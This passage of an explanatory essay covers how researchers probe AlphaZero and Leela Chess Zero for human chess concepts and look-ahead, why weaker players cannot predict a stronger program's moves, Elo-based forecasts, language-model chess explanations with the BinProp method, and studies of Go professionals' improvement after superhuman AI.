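The study also compared how AlphaZero and human players came to choose their opening moves. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always advanced the pawn in front of the king two squares, and other first moves became common only later. AlphaZero began with all 20 of White's possible first moves about equally likely and discarded most of them.

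McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a player's choices are more varied. Entropy converts to the number of equally likely moves that would give the same variety. For humans, the number rose from about 1.3 in the early games to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. For AlphaZero, it fell from 20 to between 7 and 8. AlphaZero's figure may be somewhat too high, because the random noise in its training games leaves some probability on every move.

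Most of the narrowing in AlphaZero's choice of opening moves happened quickly. Recognisable opening theory appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, just after the network had learned the basic value of the pieces. The researchers think this order makes sense, since a good opening move does little for a player who will soon give pieces away.

Separately trained versions of AlphaZero did not always prefer the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, Black can choose the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly inferior until Kramnik championed it. Of four versions of AlphaZero, two gave the Berlin a probability of around 90%, and two strongly preferred the traditional reply. Experts see little difference in quality between the two replies, so chance in training seems to have decided which one each version favoured. AlphaZero's preferences therefore do not prove that one reply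 is better. Chance may also have influenced which openings human players came to favour.

### What a successful probe proves

The study gives good evidence that a program can learn from self-play alone to represent much of what human players know about chess. This matters for understanding superhuman systems, because explanations in human terms would be unlikely to work if nothing in the network corresponded to those terms.

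But a probe can find a concept in the network even if the program doesn't use it. The network might instead track some other feature that usually accompanies king safety, and the probe's results would not show which. Researchers could test whether the program uses a concept by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether its choices change. Later work on chess networks has taken this approach. McGrath and colleagues discuss why this is hard to do cleanly. Chess concepts depend on one another. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly could also put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its behaviour might be meaningless.

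Low scores are ambiguous too. Stockfish's measure of threats combines which pieces are under attack with its programmers' opinions about how much each attack matters, so a probe for it could fail because AlphaZero's network doesn't represent the attacks or because it weighs them differently. The researchers also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula leaves such captures for its search to resolve, whereas AlphaZero's network had apparently already taken them into account.

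The largest limitation is that a probe can find only the concept its designer chose. Many scores stopped rising after about the tenth layer, so the second half of the network was probably selecting moves or computing something that wasn't on the researchers' list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no such list, which broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. They could interpret some, including one that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Those patterns may include chess ideas that people don't yet have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to extract such ideas without starting from human concepts.

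## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

A spectator who knows nothing about the inside of AlphaZero's network can predict that it will beat any human at chess, even if they have little idea how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell how their moves would differ. Asked what either man would play in a given position, he would name the move that looked best to him, so he would give the same answer for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his forecast of the result, and a win for Mr. G would count against that belief.

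Yudkowsky can make this forecast because he knows Kasparov's goal and trusts his ability to achieve it. He compares it to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict the destination, if the friend wants to go there and knows the way.

A game-playing program's goal is easy to know because its developers chose it, but knowing the goal only helps a spectator predict whether the program will achieve it. AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded winning regardless of the margin, so a spectator has good reason to expect it to win but much less reason to expect it to win by a lot.

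### Why a weaker player can't predict every move

If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play that move yourself and do at least as well as Deep Blue. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital (a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI safety), points out that this applied even to the people who programmed it. They gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they made it stronger than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

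Yudkowsky later called this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account of trying to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him nobody could write such a story. Yudkowsky draws the lesson that a character can't be much smarter than its author, because the author would have to be that smart to know what the character would think.

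Vinge drew a more sweeping conclusion about the future. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine the future increasingly felt "an opaque wall" in front of them. Vingean uncertainty is a weaker claim, since people can still predict the outcome when they know the goal. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about a mind superior to their own.

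One reader commenting on Arbital's page about the principle objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all of its calculations on paper. This is true in theory, but that person could also play as well as Deep Blue, though far too slowly to finish a game. The argument is therefore about what people can predict with their own judgement in a reasonable time. Arbital similarly limits the principle to prediction without a machine's help.

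### Why a surprising move can be a bad sign for the opponent

Not knowing a strong player's next move is different from not knowing how a die will land. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. Yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue, which relies only on your own knowledge of chess and often doesn't play the move you think best.

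Suppose you gave a queen sacrifice a probability of 1% and your opponent plays it. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the move is probably a blunder, and you can expect to win sooner. But Deep Blue plays only the move it rates highest, so if it sacrifices its queen, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you thought.

Identical forecasts for every move can lead to opposite forecasts for the game. A person with unlimited computing power could follow the probabilities through every possible continuation and calculate the chance of each result. Nobody can do this for chess, so people have to judge the likely result from other evidence, such as the player's record.

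Inferring that a surprising move is strong is only as reliable as the player's record. An observer who made that inference would have been right about AlphaGo's move 37 but wrong about its move 79 in the fourth game, which was a blunder. A player who is usually stronger can still be unreliable in a particular kind of position, and the observer can't tell from surprise alone whether this is such a position.

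### How sure the forecast can be

The Elo rating system turns a player's record into a forecast of results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. The formula uses no information about how either player plays. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger player's favour by ten.

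| Rating lead (D) | Stronger player's expected score (E) | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 point in 2 games |
| 200 | 0.76 | 1 point in about 4 games |
| 400 | 0.91 | 1 point in 11 games |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 point in 101 games |
| 1,446 | 0.9998 | 1 point in about 4,100 games |

The last row is the gap between the ratings Silver and colleagues gave to AlphaGo Zero (5,185) and to the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol (3,739).

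AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over that version is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems. The rating of 5,185 belongs to the larger, later network, which didn't play in that match. Also, 100 games are too few to measure such a large gap, because a program with a lead of only 600 points would have roughly one chance in twenty of winning all of them.

The match against AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten top professionals online, is a better test. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher, which gives an expected score of 0.87, and it won 89 of the 100 games. The agreement is more impressive because the ratings came from games played at five seconds per move, while each side had two hours in the match.

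Comparisons with people are less precise. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. With a gap of 1,500 points, the formula would give a human about one win in 5,600 games. But this figure depends on a few results against human players. Silver and colleagues tied their scale to human ratings by including AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games among the programs would have been unrealistically high.

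AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol are too few to measure the gap between them precisely. The 4–1 score suggests a lead of about 240 Elo points, but a player equal to Lee would have almost a one in five chance of winning at least four of the five games. AlphaGo Zero would almost certainly beat any human in ordinary play, but nobody has enough data to tell whether a human would win one game in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

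The formula also assumes that a single number captures each player's strength against every opponent. The programs that researchers trained to attack KataGo violate this assumption, because they beat KataGo but lose to amateurs.

### How many moves a weaker player can predict

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as an impossibility result. For games, the argument about copying Deep Blue shows that a weaker player can't predict every move, but it does not rule out predicting most of them.

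Some moves are easy to predict at any level of skill. A chess player in check may have only one legal reply, and a player who has just lost a queen in an exchange will nearly always take the opponent's queen in return. In Go, a player whose large group is down to its last liberty usually has to save it at once. A beginner who knows the rules can predict many such moves by a superhuman program.

When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network on positions from professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 51.3% of the time. This is a rough measure of how much expert and machine choices overlap, and the agreement is high given that more than 300 legal moves are available in much of a Go game.

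The figure is only an indirect test of how well people can predict a superhuman program. The professionals were trying to win their own games, and might have done better or worse if they had been trying to guess the program's choice. The network also chose its moves without any search, which made it slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The full program may have agreed with the professionals more or less often.

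Programs built to predict people are wrong nearly as often. The network that Silver and colleagues trained to imitate humans predicted 54.3% of the moves in the same professional games. In chess, Monroe and colleagues report that their own program, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for its successor Maia-2, and 55.9% for a rival called Allie. These chess scores come from online blitz games and exclude each game's first ten moves, which a program can easily memorise, and moves made when a player was nearly out of time.

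These numbers measure how well programs predict human moves, not how well people can predict a superhuman chess program. They do show that failing to predict almost half of a player's moves is no sign that the player is superior. Human choices vary with taste, habit and error, and a program can also be hard to predict for reasons other than superior skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that looks for strategies where people have difficulty searching. Such an AI could constantly surprise people while being worse than they are overall.

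### Why the missed moves matter most

A match rate treats all mistakes as equal. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, which uses chess programs to assess human players, partly addresses this by defining two rates. One counts how often a player chose the program's first choice. The other also counts any move the program rated equally good. Someone who guesses the wrong one of two equally good moves has failed to predict the program but has still picked a move that is just as good.

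Suppose a player predicts a chess program's moves with 90% accuracy and plays the predicted moves in a 40-move game. If each prediction is independent and equally likely to be right, the player will differ from the program about four times and has less than a 2% chance of matching it throughout. The differences don't matter if the moves are equally good, but if one of them allows a forced checkmate, the player can lose however good the other 39 moves are. The player's results therefore depend on how much worse the wrongly predicted moves are than the program's, as well as on how many there are.

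AlphaGo Zero's policy network is, in effect, trained to predict AlphaGo Zero's own moves. The larger version learned from 29 million games, so its predictions are exceptionally well informed. Yet a player that always makes the network's most likely move is rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

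That exact number means little, since nobody has played enough games to check it, but the size of the gap shows that practice at predicting a stronger player can still leave a predictor far weaker than that player. This is probably because the remaining errors include moves that decide games, such as those in a fight where only one reply saves a group. We can't confirm this from the ratings alone, because they don't show which moves the network got wrong, and many small errors could also add up to a loss.

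### Endgame tablebases

In a simple enough game, a person may already know a best reply to every move, so a more intelligent opponent has no way to gain an advantage. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the game.

Chess with only a few pieces on the board is also solved, but the solution is far too large for anyone to memorise. Computers store it in endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position under perfect play. A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It first finds every position from which a player can checkmate in one move, then every position in which all of the opponent's moves allow one of those checkmates. It keeps working backwards in this way until it finds no new wins. The remaining positions are draws.

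Complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. The longest forced checkmate in these positions takes 549 moves. A novice with access to the tablebase could name a perfect move at every step. This doesn't contradict the argument about Deep Blue, because the novice is relying on a machine and, while it is available, plays as well as it does.

But the novice wouldn't understand the moves, and a grandmaster might not either. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win with six pieces on the board that takes more than 200 moves. He found the moves inhuman and thought a grandmaster understood them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

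Krabbé was giving his impression of an extreme case, and he didn't test any grandmasters. Players understand many shorter tablebase wins well, including how a king helps a lone pawn reach the far side of the board. But for the longest wins, a tablebase provides complete prediction without an explanation. It shows whether a move preserves the win and how many moves remain until checkmate, but it contains no plan that a player could learn and apply to another position.

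## Explaining a superhuman program's moves in human terms

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a chess puzzle in which White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. Black has no other reply. Once the pawn has taken the knight, White moves a rook to the edge of the board and gives checkmate. Someone who asks why the knight move is good could get three kinds of answer:

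- The line of play that justifies it: the knight moves, the pawn takes it, and the rook gives checkmate. To test this answer, a player looks for a better defence. Here there is none.
- A general idea that a player can use again, such as that giving up a knight can drag a pawn out of the king's defences and let a rook in. The test is whether the idea works in new positions and tells them apart from similar positions where the sacrifice fails.
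- The computation inside the program that led it to choose the move. To test an account of this, researchers change part of the program's internal state and see whether its choice changes as the account predicts.

An explanation of a move can give the line of play that follows, an idea that makes sense of the move, or the reason the program chose it, and it can be right about one of these without giving the others. A tablebase gives perfect lines but no ideas, and a good idea may have had nothing to do with why the program chose the move.

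Lines of play are the easiest explanations to get, because chess programs display them. A short forced win needs little more explanation. But when a quiet move gains a small advantage, the line ends at a position that the program scores as, say, one pawn better, and a player still has to work out why.

### Testing whether an idea carries over

Naming a tactic doesn't explain when it works. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote seven common patterns as logical rules, including the pin and the fork (an attack on two pieces at once). Each rule suggested moves wherever its pattern matched. They tested the rules on 325,830 positions and found that, by Stockfish's evaluation, all seven fell further short of the best moves than random legal moves did. Most did better than random when evaluated by a program that imitates beginners.

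Press and Golubev published a test of explanations in October 2026, using 100 positions from master-level games. In each position, Stockfish 18's best move gave an advantage of about one pawn, and another plausible move lost most or all of that advantage. They left out forced checkmates because the sequence of moves is already an explanation.

After each of the two moves, Stockfish played both sides until the position was quiet, with no check and no immediate tactic to win material. It then branched into several continuations. This produced 12 "positive" positions, where the advantage remained, and 12 "negative" ones, which followed the weaker move.

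A language model had to explain the difference with a motif, a small program that returns true or false for any position. A good motif returns true for the positives and false for the negatives. But the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" passed that test in one case only because the pawn happened to be there after one move and not after the other. Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle.

To expose brittle motifs, they took the positive continuations and had the player with the advantage make a weaker move later on that lost the advantage. The resulting positions, which they call nearby negatives, look much like the positives. For example, the pawn is still on d6, but Black is no longer better.

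The language model received four positives and four negatives, but no nearby negatives. Press and Golubev then scored its motifs on 24 new positions, eight of each of these three types. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any type, so a motif that is wrong about every nearby negative scores zero, however well it does on the other two types.

### Language models as explainers

Eight language models did poorly when asked directly for three motifs per position. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced one that required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5. A motif from Opus 5, also by Anthropic, required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both fitted the examples but scored zero. A few of the motifs were much better. One from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king, and it scored 0.875.

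Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first builds a collection of motifs. The language model proposes one motif at a time for 100 rounds, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between these two percentages is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a particular move, it picks motifs that have a large gap overall and also fit the example positions, and a language model puts them into ordinary words.

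| Model | Score with direct prompting | Score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |

BinProp improved every model's score, but its comparison with direct prompting is uneven. A directly prompted model works from eight positions, while BinProp gives it feedback from 200,000 positions that Stockfish has already evaluated. The gain shows that checking ideas against a lot of evidence helps, which is also how human players come to trust an idea.

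The absolute scores are harder to interpret. A function that answered at random would average about 0.35, higher than any model's score. It would be right about half the time in each group, and its worst group would usually be below half. Real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so they often get a whole group wrong and score zero. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that BinProp explained 30% of the moves.

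Some evidence suggests that higher-scoring motifs contain more chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had them choose between continuations of the better and the weaker move. Evaluators built from higher-scoring motifs agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

The evidence from people is weaker. Fifteen titled players, all below grandmaster, compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%. That range includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On pairs where everyone agreed, BinProp's share rose to 74.6%, but with 71 choices the interval was even wider. Press and Golubev asked the players only which explanation they preferred,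 and did not test whether anyone could use the explanations to find better moves.

Some of the motifs are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops when the opponent doesn't, but others would be hard for a person to use. Nearly all of Fable 5's motifs combine several ideas, and one of them can apply because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. A player who learns only that this motif applies still doesn't know which of those reasons matters in the position.

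BinProp also raised all eight models' scores in Go, with KataGo evaluating the positions. The best four scored between 0.30 and 0.31, compared with 0.16 to 0.25 when prompted directly. One of the Go motifs compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties, which a Go teacher might point to.

Press and Golubev say their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's own reasoning, and BinProp doesn't examine Stockfish's internals. By contrast, an earlier method, Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, uses probes to find which of 21 human concepts stand out in Leela Chess Zero's network, then gives the top five to a language model. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, this method scored only 0.051. Part of the shortfall may come from translating the commentary into motifs, since commentary that couldn't be translated scored zero.

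A language model could in principle do more than write a comment. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AlphaZero that could hold a conversation, work out what a player already understands and design puzzles to teach the next idea.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Research on how these programs compute their moves has concentrated on Leela Chess Zero, whose network is publicly available. Jenner and colleagues switched off its tree search and studied the policy network alone, which is still rated above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. They wanted to know whether the network considers future moves internally or only recognises patterns in the current position.

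The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve these, and kept only those that the full-strength network got right. About 22,500 remained.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land. In the knight puzzle, that is the square from which the rook will give checkmate.

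"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" mainly used activation patching to study the chess network Leela. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and, at one layer, replaced one square's activations with those from the altered position. If Leela then gave the winning move a much lower probability, that square must have held information that the choice depended on.

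Two squares were bound to matter: the one where the position had changed and the one where the winning move lands. The square where the player's following move lands also mattered a great deal. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

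Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the current choice. One of the network's 360 attention heads, components that pass information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of the future move to that of the immediate move. A single number controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When the researchers set it to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%.

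Finally, a probe predicted the landing square of the future move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Unlike with the AlphaZero probes, the patching and the disabled connection provide evidence that the network uses this information.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the winning move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. They also followed only one line of play and did not work out the full algorithm.

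Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh, counting the opponent's replies), though the traces of the fourth were faint. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, patching a square that belonged to one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, so it seems to consider both.

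Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network that plans should cope better with unfamiliar positions, so Cruz suggests testing the network on positions that were not in its training data or on chess with slightly altered rules.

### Solutions that the network discards

Finding look-ahead in a network isn't enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the same Leela network and worked out which move it would choose at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranked first in the middle of the network but no longer did by the end.

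The network's look-ahead appeared normal in the puzzles it failed to solve. The landing square of the future move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solved. In 97% of cases, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose.

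The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, was overriding the solution. They measured how each layer's preferred moves affected features such as king safety and threats, and found that the later layers favoured safer moves.

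They then adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

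This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But with the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must do more than restore discarded solutions. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one.

Tree search usually corrects the error. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, the winning move received the most visits in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. An explanation of the policy network's choice can therefore be correct without explaining the move the full program plays.

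### Human concepts in the deeper layers

If later layers can override earlier ones, it matters whether human concepts remain readable in every layer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at about grandmaster level without search and so isn't superhuman. They looked for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). One of their methods finds a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations that separates positions with the concept from positions without it.

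Their probes were typically right 70–85% of the time in the early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18 (guessing would give 50%). They conclude that the network's processing becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. A less dramatic explanation is that the network has already used the concept by the later layers and no longer keeps it in a form the probes can read. Cruz found that probes for future moves in Leela lost accuracy sharply at the last layer, and gave a similar explanation.

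Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions for the test. Probes fitted to ordinary chess did worse on every concept. The paper's summary reports a loss of 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy with the concept vectors fell from 77–86% to 71–77%.

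Probes for chess concepts in the network lost some accuracy on Chess960 positions but kept most of it. The researchers take the loss as a sign that the network memorised patterns and did not grasp the concepts. The network does play Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, which fits their view. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary positions, so some of the loss may be a failure of the probes.

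In *Chessformer*, from May 2026, Monroe and colleagues looked for concepts without choosing them in advance. They trained a second, simpler network to reproduce part of the chess network's computation using 8,192 separate features, and examined the positions that activated each feature most strongly. Many of the features in their sample matched tactics such as forks and pins. Some that were puzzling at first became clear once the researchers saw which squares activated them.

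Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not test whether changing a feature changes the move. The features also come from Maia-3, not from the much stronger network they built for Leela. Maia-3 is trained to predict human moves, so it is likely to represent human ideas.

### Which moves people can now explain

People can best explain a superhuman program's move when it starts a short forced win, because they can follow the line and check every defence themselves.

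Explanations of quiet moves that gain a small advantage rely on general ideas, some from strong players such as Sadler and Regan and some now from language models. AlphaGo's Move 37 is one such move. A few of the language models' ideas hold up well when tested against similar cases where they should not apply, but most do not. Human commentators' explanations have rarely been tested this way.

Explanations of how the program computed its choice cover the fewest moves. Researchers can trace part of how Leela's policy network solves certain tactical puzzles, but in most of those positions the line of play already explains the move. They can't yet do the same for a quiet move that the full program chooses after a long search, which is the kind of move players most need explained.

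## How much Go professionals improved after 2016

A Go player can learn from a program to choose better moves without being able to explain them. Professional Go is a good place to measure this learning because archives hold complete records of major games from many decades. Tournament rules also forbid players to use programs during a game, so any improvement has to come from what they learned beforehand.

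Researchers have used superhuman programs to grade professionals' moves, because the players' results against one another can't show how much they all improved. If they all became stronger by the same amount, each would win as often as before and their ratings would stay the same.

### How to grade 5.8 million moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the first 60 moves of each professional game in a sample from 1950 to 2021, about 5.8 million moves in total. For each move, the researchers had KataGo simulate 10,000 game patterns to compare the move with the one KataGo would have played.

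They define a move's decision quality as

100% − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the move played)

where both win rates are KataGo's estimates of the player's chance of winning. Playing KataGo's own choice scores 100%.

They also looked for the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their database. They call this the novel move and subtract its number from 60 to get the game's novelty.

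Suppose a game from 2019 repeats the first ten moves of a game from 2005, and then Black's move 11 produces a sequence that no earlier game contains. KataGo gives Black a 46.0% chance of winning after its own preferred move and 44.5% after the move Black played. The decision quality of move 11 is 100 − 1.5 = 98.5%, and the novelty of the game is 60 − 11 = 49. If the first new sequence had appeared ten moves later, at move 21, the novelty would have been 39.

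A high novelty score doesn't imply good play, since a terrible third move would also score high. The score also tends to fall over time because the database grows each year, which leaves later players more sequences to repeat by accident.

### Sixty-six flat years, then a jump

Shin and colleagues adjusted their yearly figures for differences between players, in effect comparing each player with the same player in other years. They were surprised to find that decision quality barely changed between 1950 and 2016. It then rose sharply. ZME Science reports that the yearly figure stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016 and was above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These appear to be percentage points relative to 1950, the baseline year.

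The flat line may hide some earlier progress. If each generation of professionals had played better than the last, but nobody improved during their own career, the adjustment would count all of that progress as differences between players, not between years. So the result is better evidence that individual professionals suddenly began to improve than that the profession as a whole had not improved for 66 years.

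Novelty declined gradually as the database grew, then also rose sharply. ZME Science reports that 63% of games had novel strategies in 2015 and 88% did in 2018. It must be using a narrower definition of novelty, because 99% of the games that Shin and colleagues examined differed from every earlier game by move 21.

The researchers then compared novel moves with all other moves, adjusting for the player and the move number. The table shows average decision quality in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves before superhuman AI.

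| | Before superhuman AI | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Players' average loss from leaving the known sequences fell from 0.61 points to about 0.09 after 2016. By these figures, novel moves improved more than familiar ones but remained slightly worse. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* overstates this when it says that novel moves came to contribute more to decision quality than familiar ones.

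There is little evidence that AI improved human play by increasing novelty, although the study's title suggests it did. By the researchers' definition, each game has only one novel move, or about one in every 60 moves they graded. Although novel moves improved more than other moves, they account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better. But it is at least as likely that studying with programs made players both stronger and more willing to leave familiar sequences. Shin and colleagues list the causal role of novelty as an open question.

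### The years around 2017 in more detail

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined a shorter period more closely. They collected 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. They then used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of each game, which took about three months of computing. They measured move quality as the average difference in win rate between a player's 15 moves of those 30 and Leela Zero's best alternatives.

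Choi and colleagues divided the period at February 2017, when an update gave Leela, an older program by the developer who later started Leela Zero, the kind of neural networks that AlphaGo used. They treat the updated Leela as the first publicly available program stronger than the best humans.

Before the update, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points (30.5%) smaller when the researchers compared the same players and adjusted for their opponents. Over 15 moves, a player would lose about 37 points at the old rate and about 26 at the new one. Games remained close because the opponent was losing a similar amount.

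To learn how the improvement came about, the researchers counted how often professionals played Leela Zero's first choice. The rate was low and steady before February 2017 and then climbed, and the rates for its top three and top five choices followed the same pattern. The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that most of the gain came from making fewer errors, defined as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and from making the worst mistake of the game less severe.

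Part of that second result follows automatically, because the average loss has to fall when large losses become rarer. But it does show that players improved mainly by making fewer bad moves, rather than by replacing good moves with slightly better ones.

The improvement was greatest early in the game, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the greater uncertainty at that stage. With most of the board empty, players can't calculate what an opening move will lead to, so they learn more from a program's estimate than they would in a fight they could calculate themselves.

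| | Shin and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–2021 | 2015–2019 |
| Moves graded | 5.8 million | 749,190 |
| Part of each game | First 60 moves | First 30 moves |
| Program that graded | KataGo | Leela Zero |
| Dividing line | 2016–2017 taken together | February 2017 |
| Average gain per move | About 0.6 points | 0.756 points |

The two estimates are close, considering the differences in period, program and number of moves.

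### Grading players with the programs they study

The two studies used KataGo and Leela Zero to judge whether professionals had improved, but professionals now train with those same programs. A player who copied a program's habits would get better grades even if some of those habits were arbitrary. Programs do have arbitrary habits. In chess, for example, separately trained versions of AlphaZero preferred different but about equally good replies to the Ruy Lopez.

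The usual answer is that a superhuman program beats professionals in nearly every even game, so its preferences must on the whole be better than theirs, and a player whose choices move closer to the program's should on the whole play better. Arbitrary preferences also have a limited effect on a measure based on win rates. If two moves are equally good, the program will normally give them similar estimates, so choosing the one it ranks lower makes almost no difference to a player's score. Arbitrary preferences have a larger effect on a count of how often players match the program's first choice.

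This answer is incomplete because a program's win rate assumes strong play from both sides. A move that is best for KataGo may lead to a position that only KataGo can handle, and a professional might do better with a simpler move that KataGo rates a point lower. Professionals who copied such moves would get higher grades but might win less often.

Using a second program to grade moves helps only a little, because KataGo and Leela Zero work in much the same way and may share errors. Cerioli and colleagues, who also grade moves with KataGo, warn that this choice may favour programs of similar design. They add that certain configurations of stones can cause systematic errors in KataGo's evaluations, though this probably matters little in the opening.

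Choi and colleagues found that players with better move quality went on to win more games. This is their one check of the grades against something other than a program's evaluations, since the rules of Go determine who wins. It can't prove that the professionals of 2019 would beat those of 2015.

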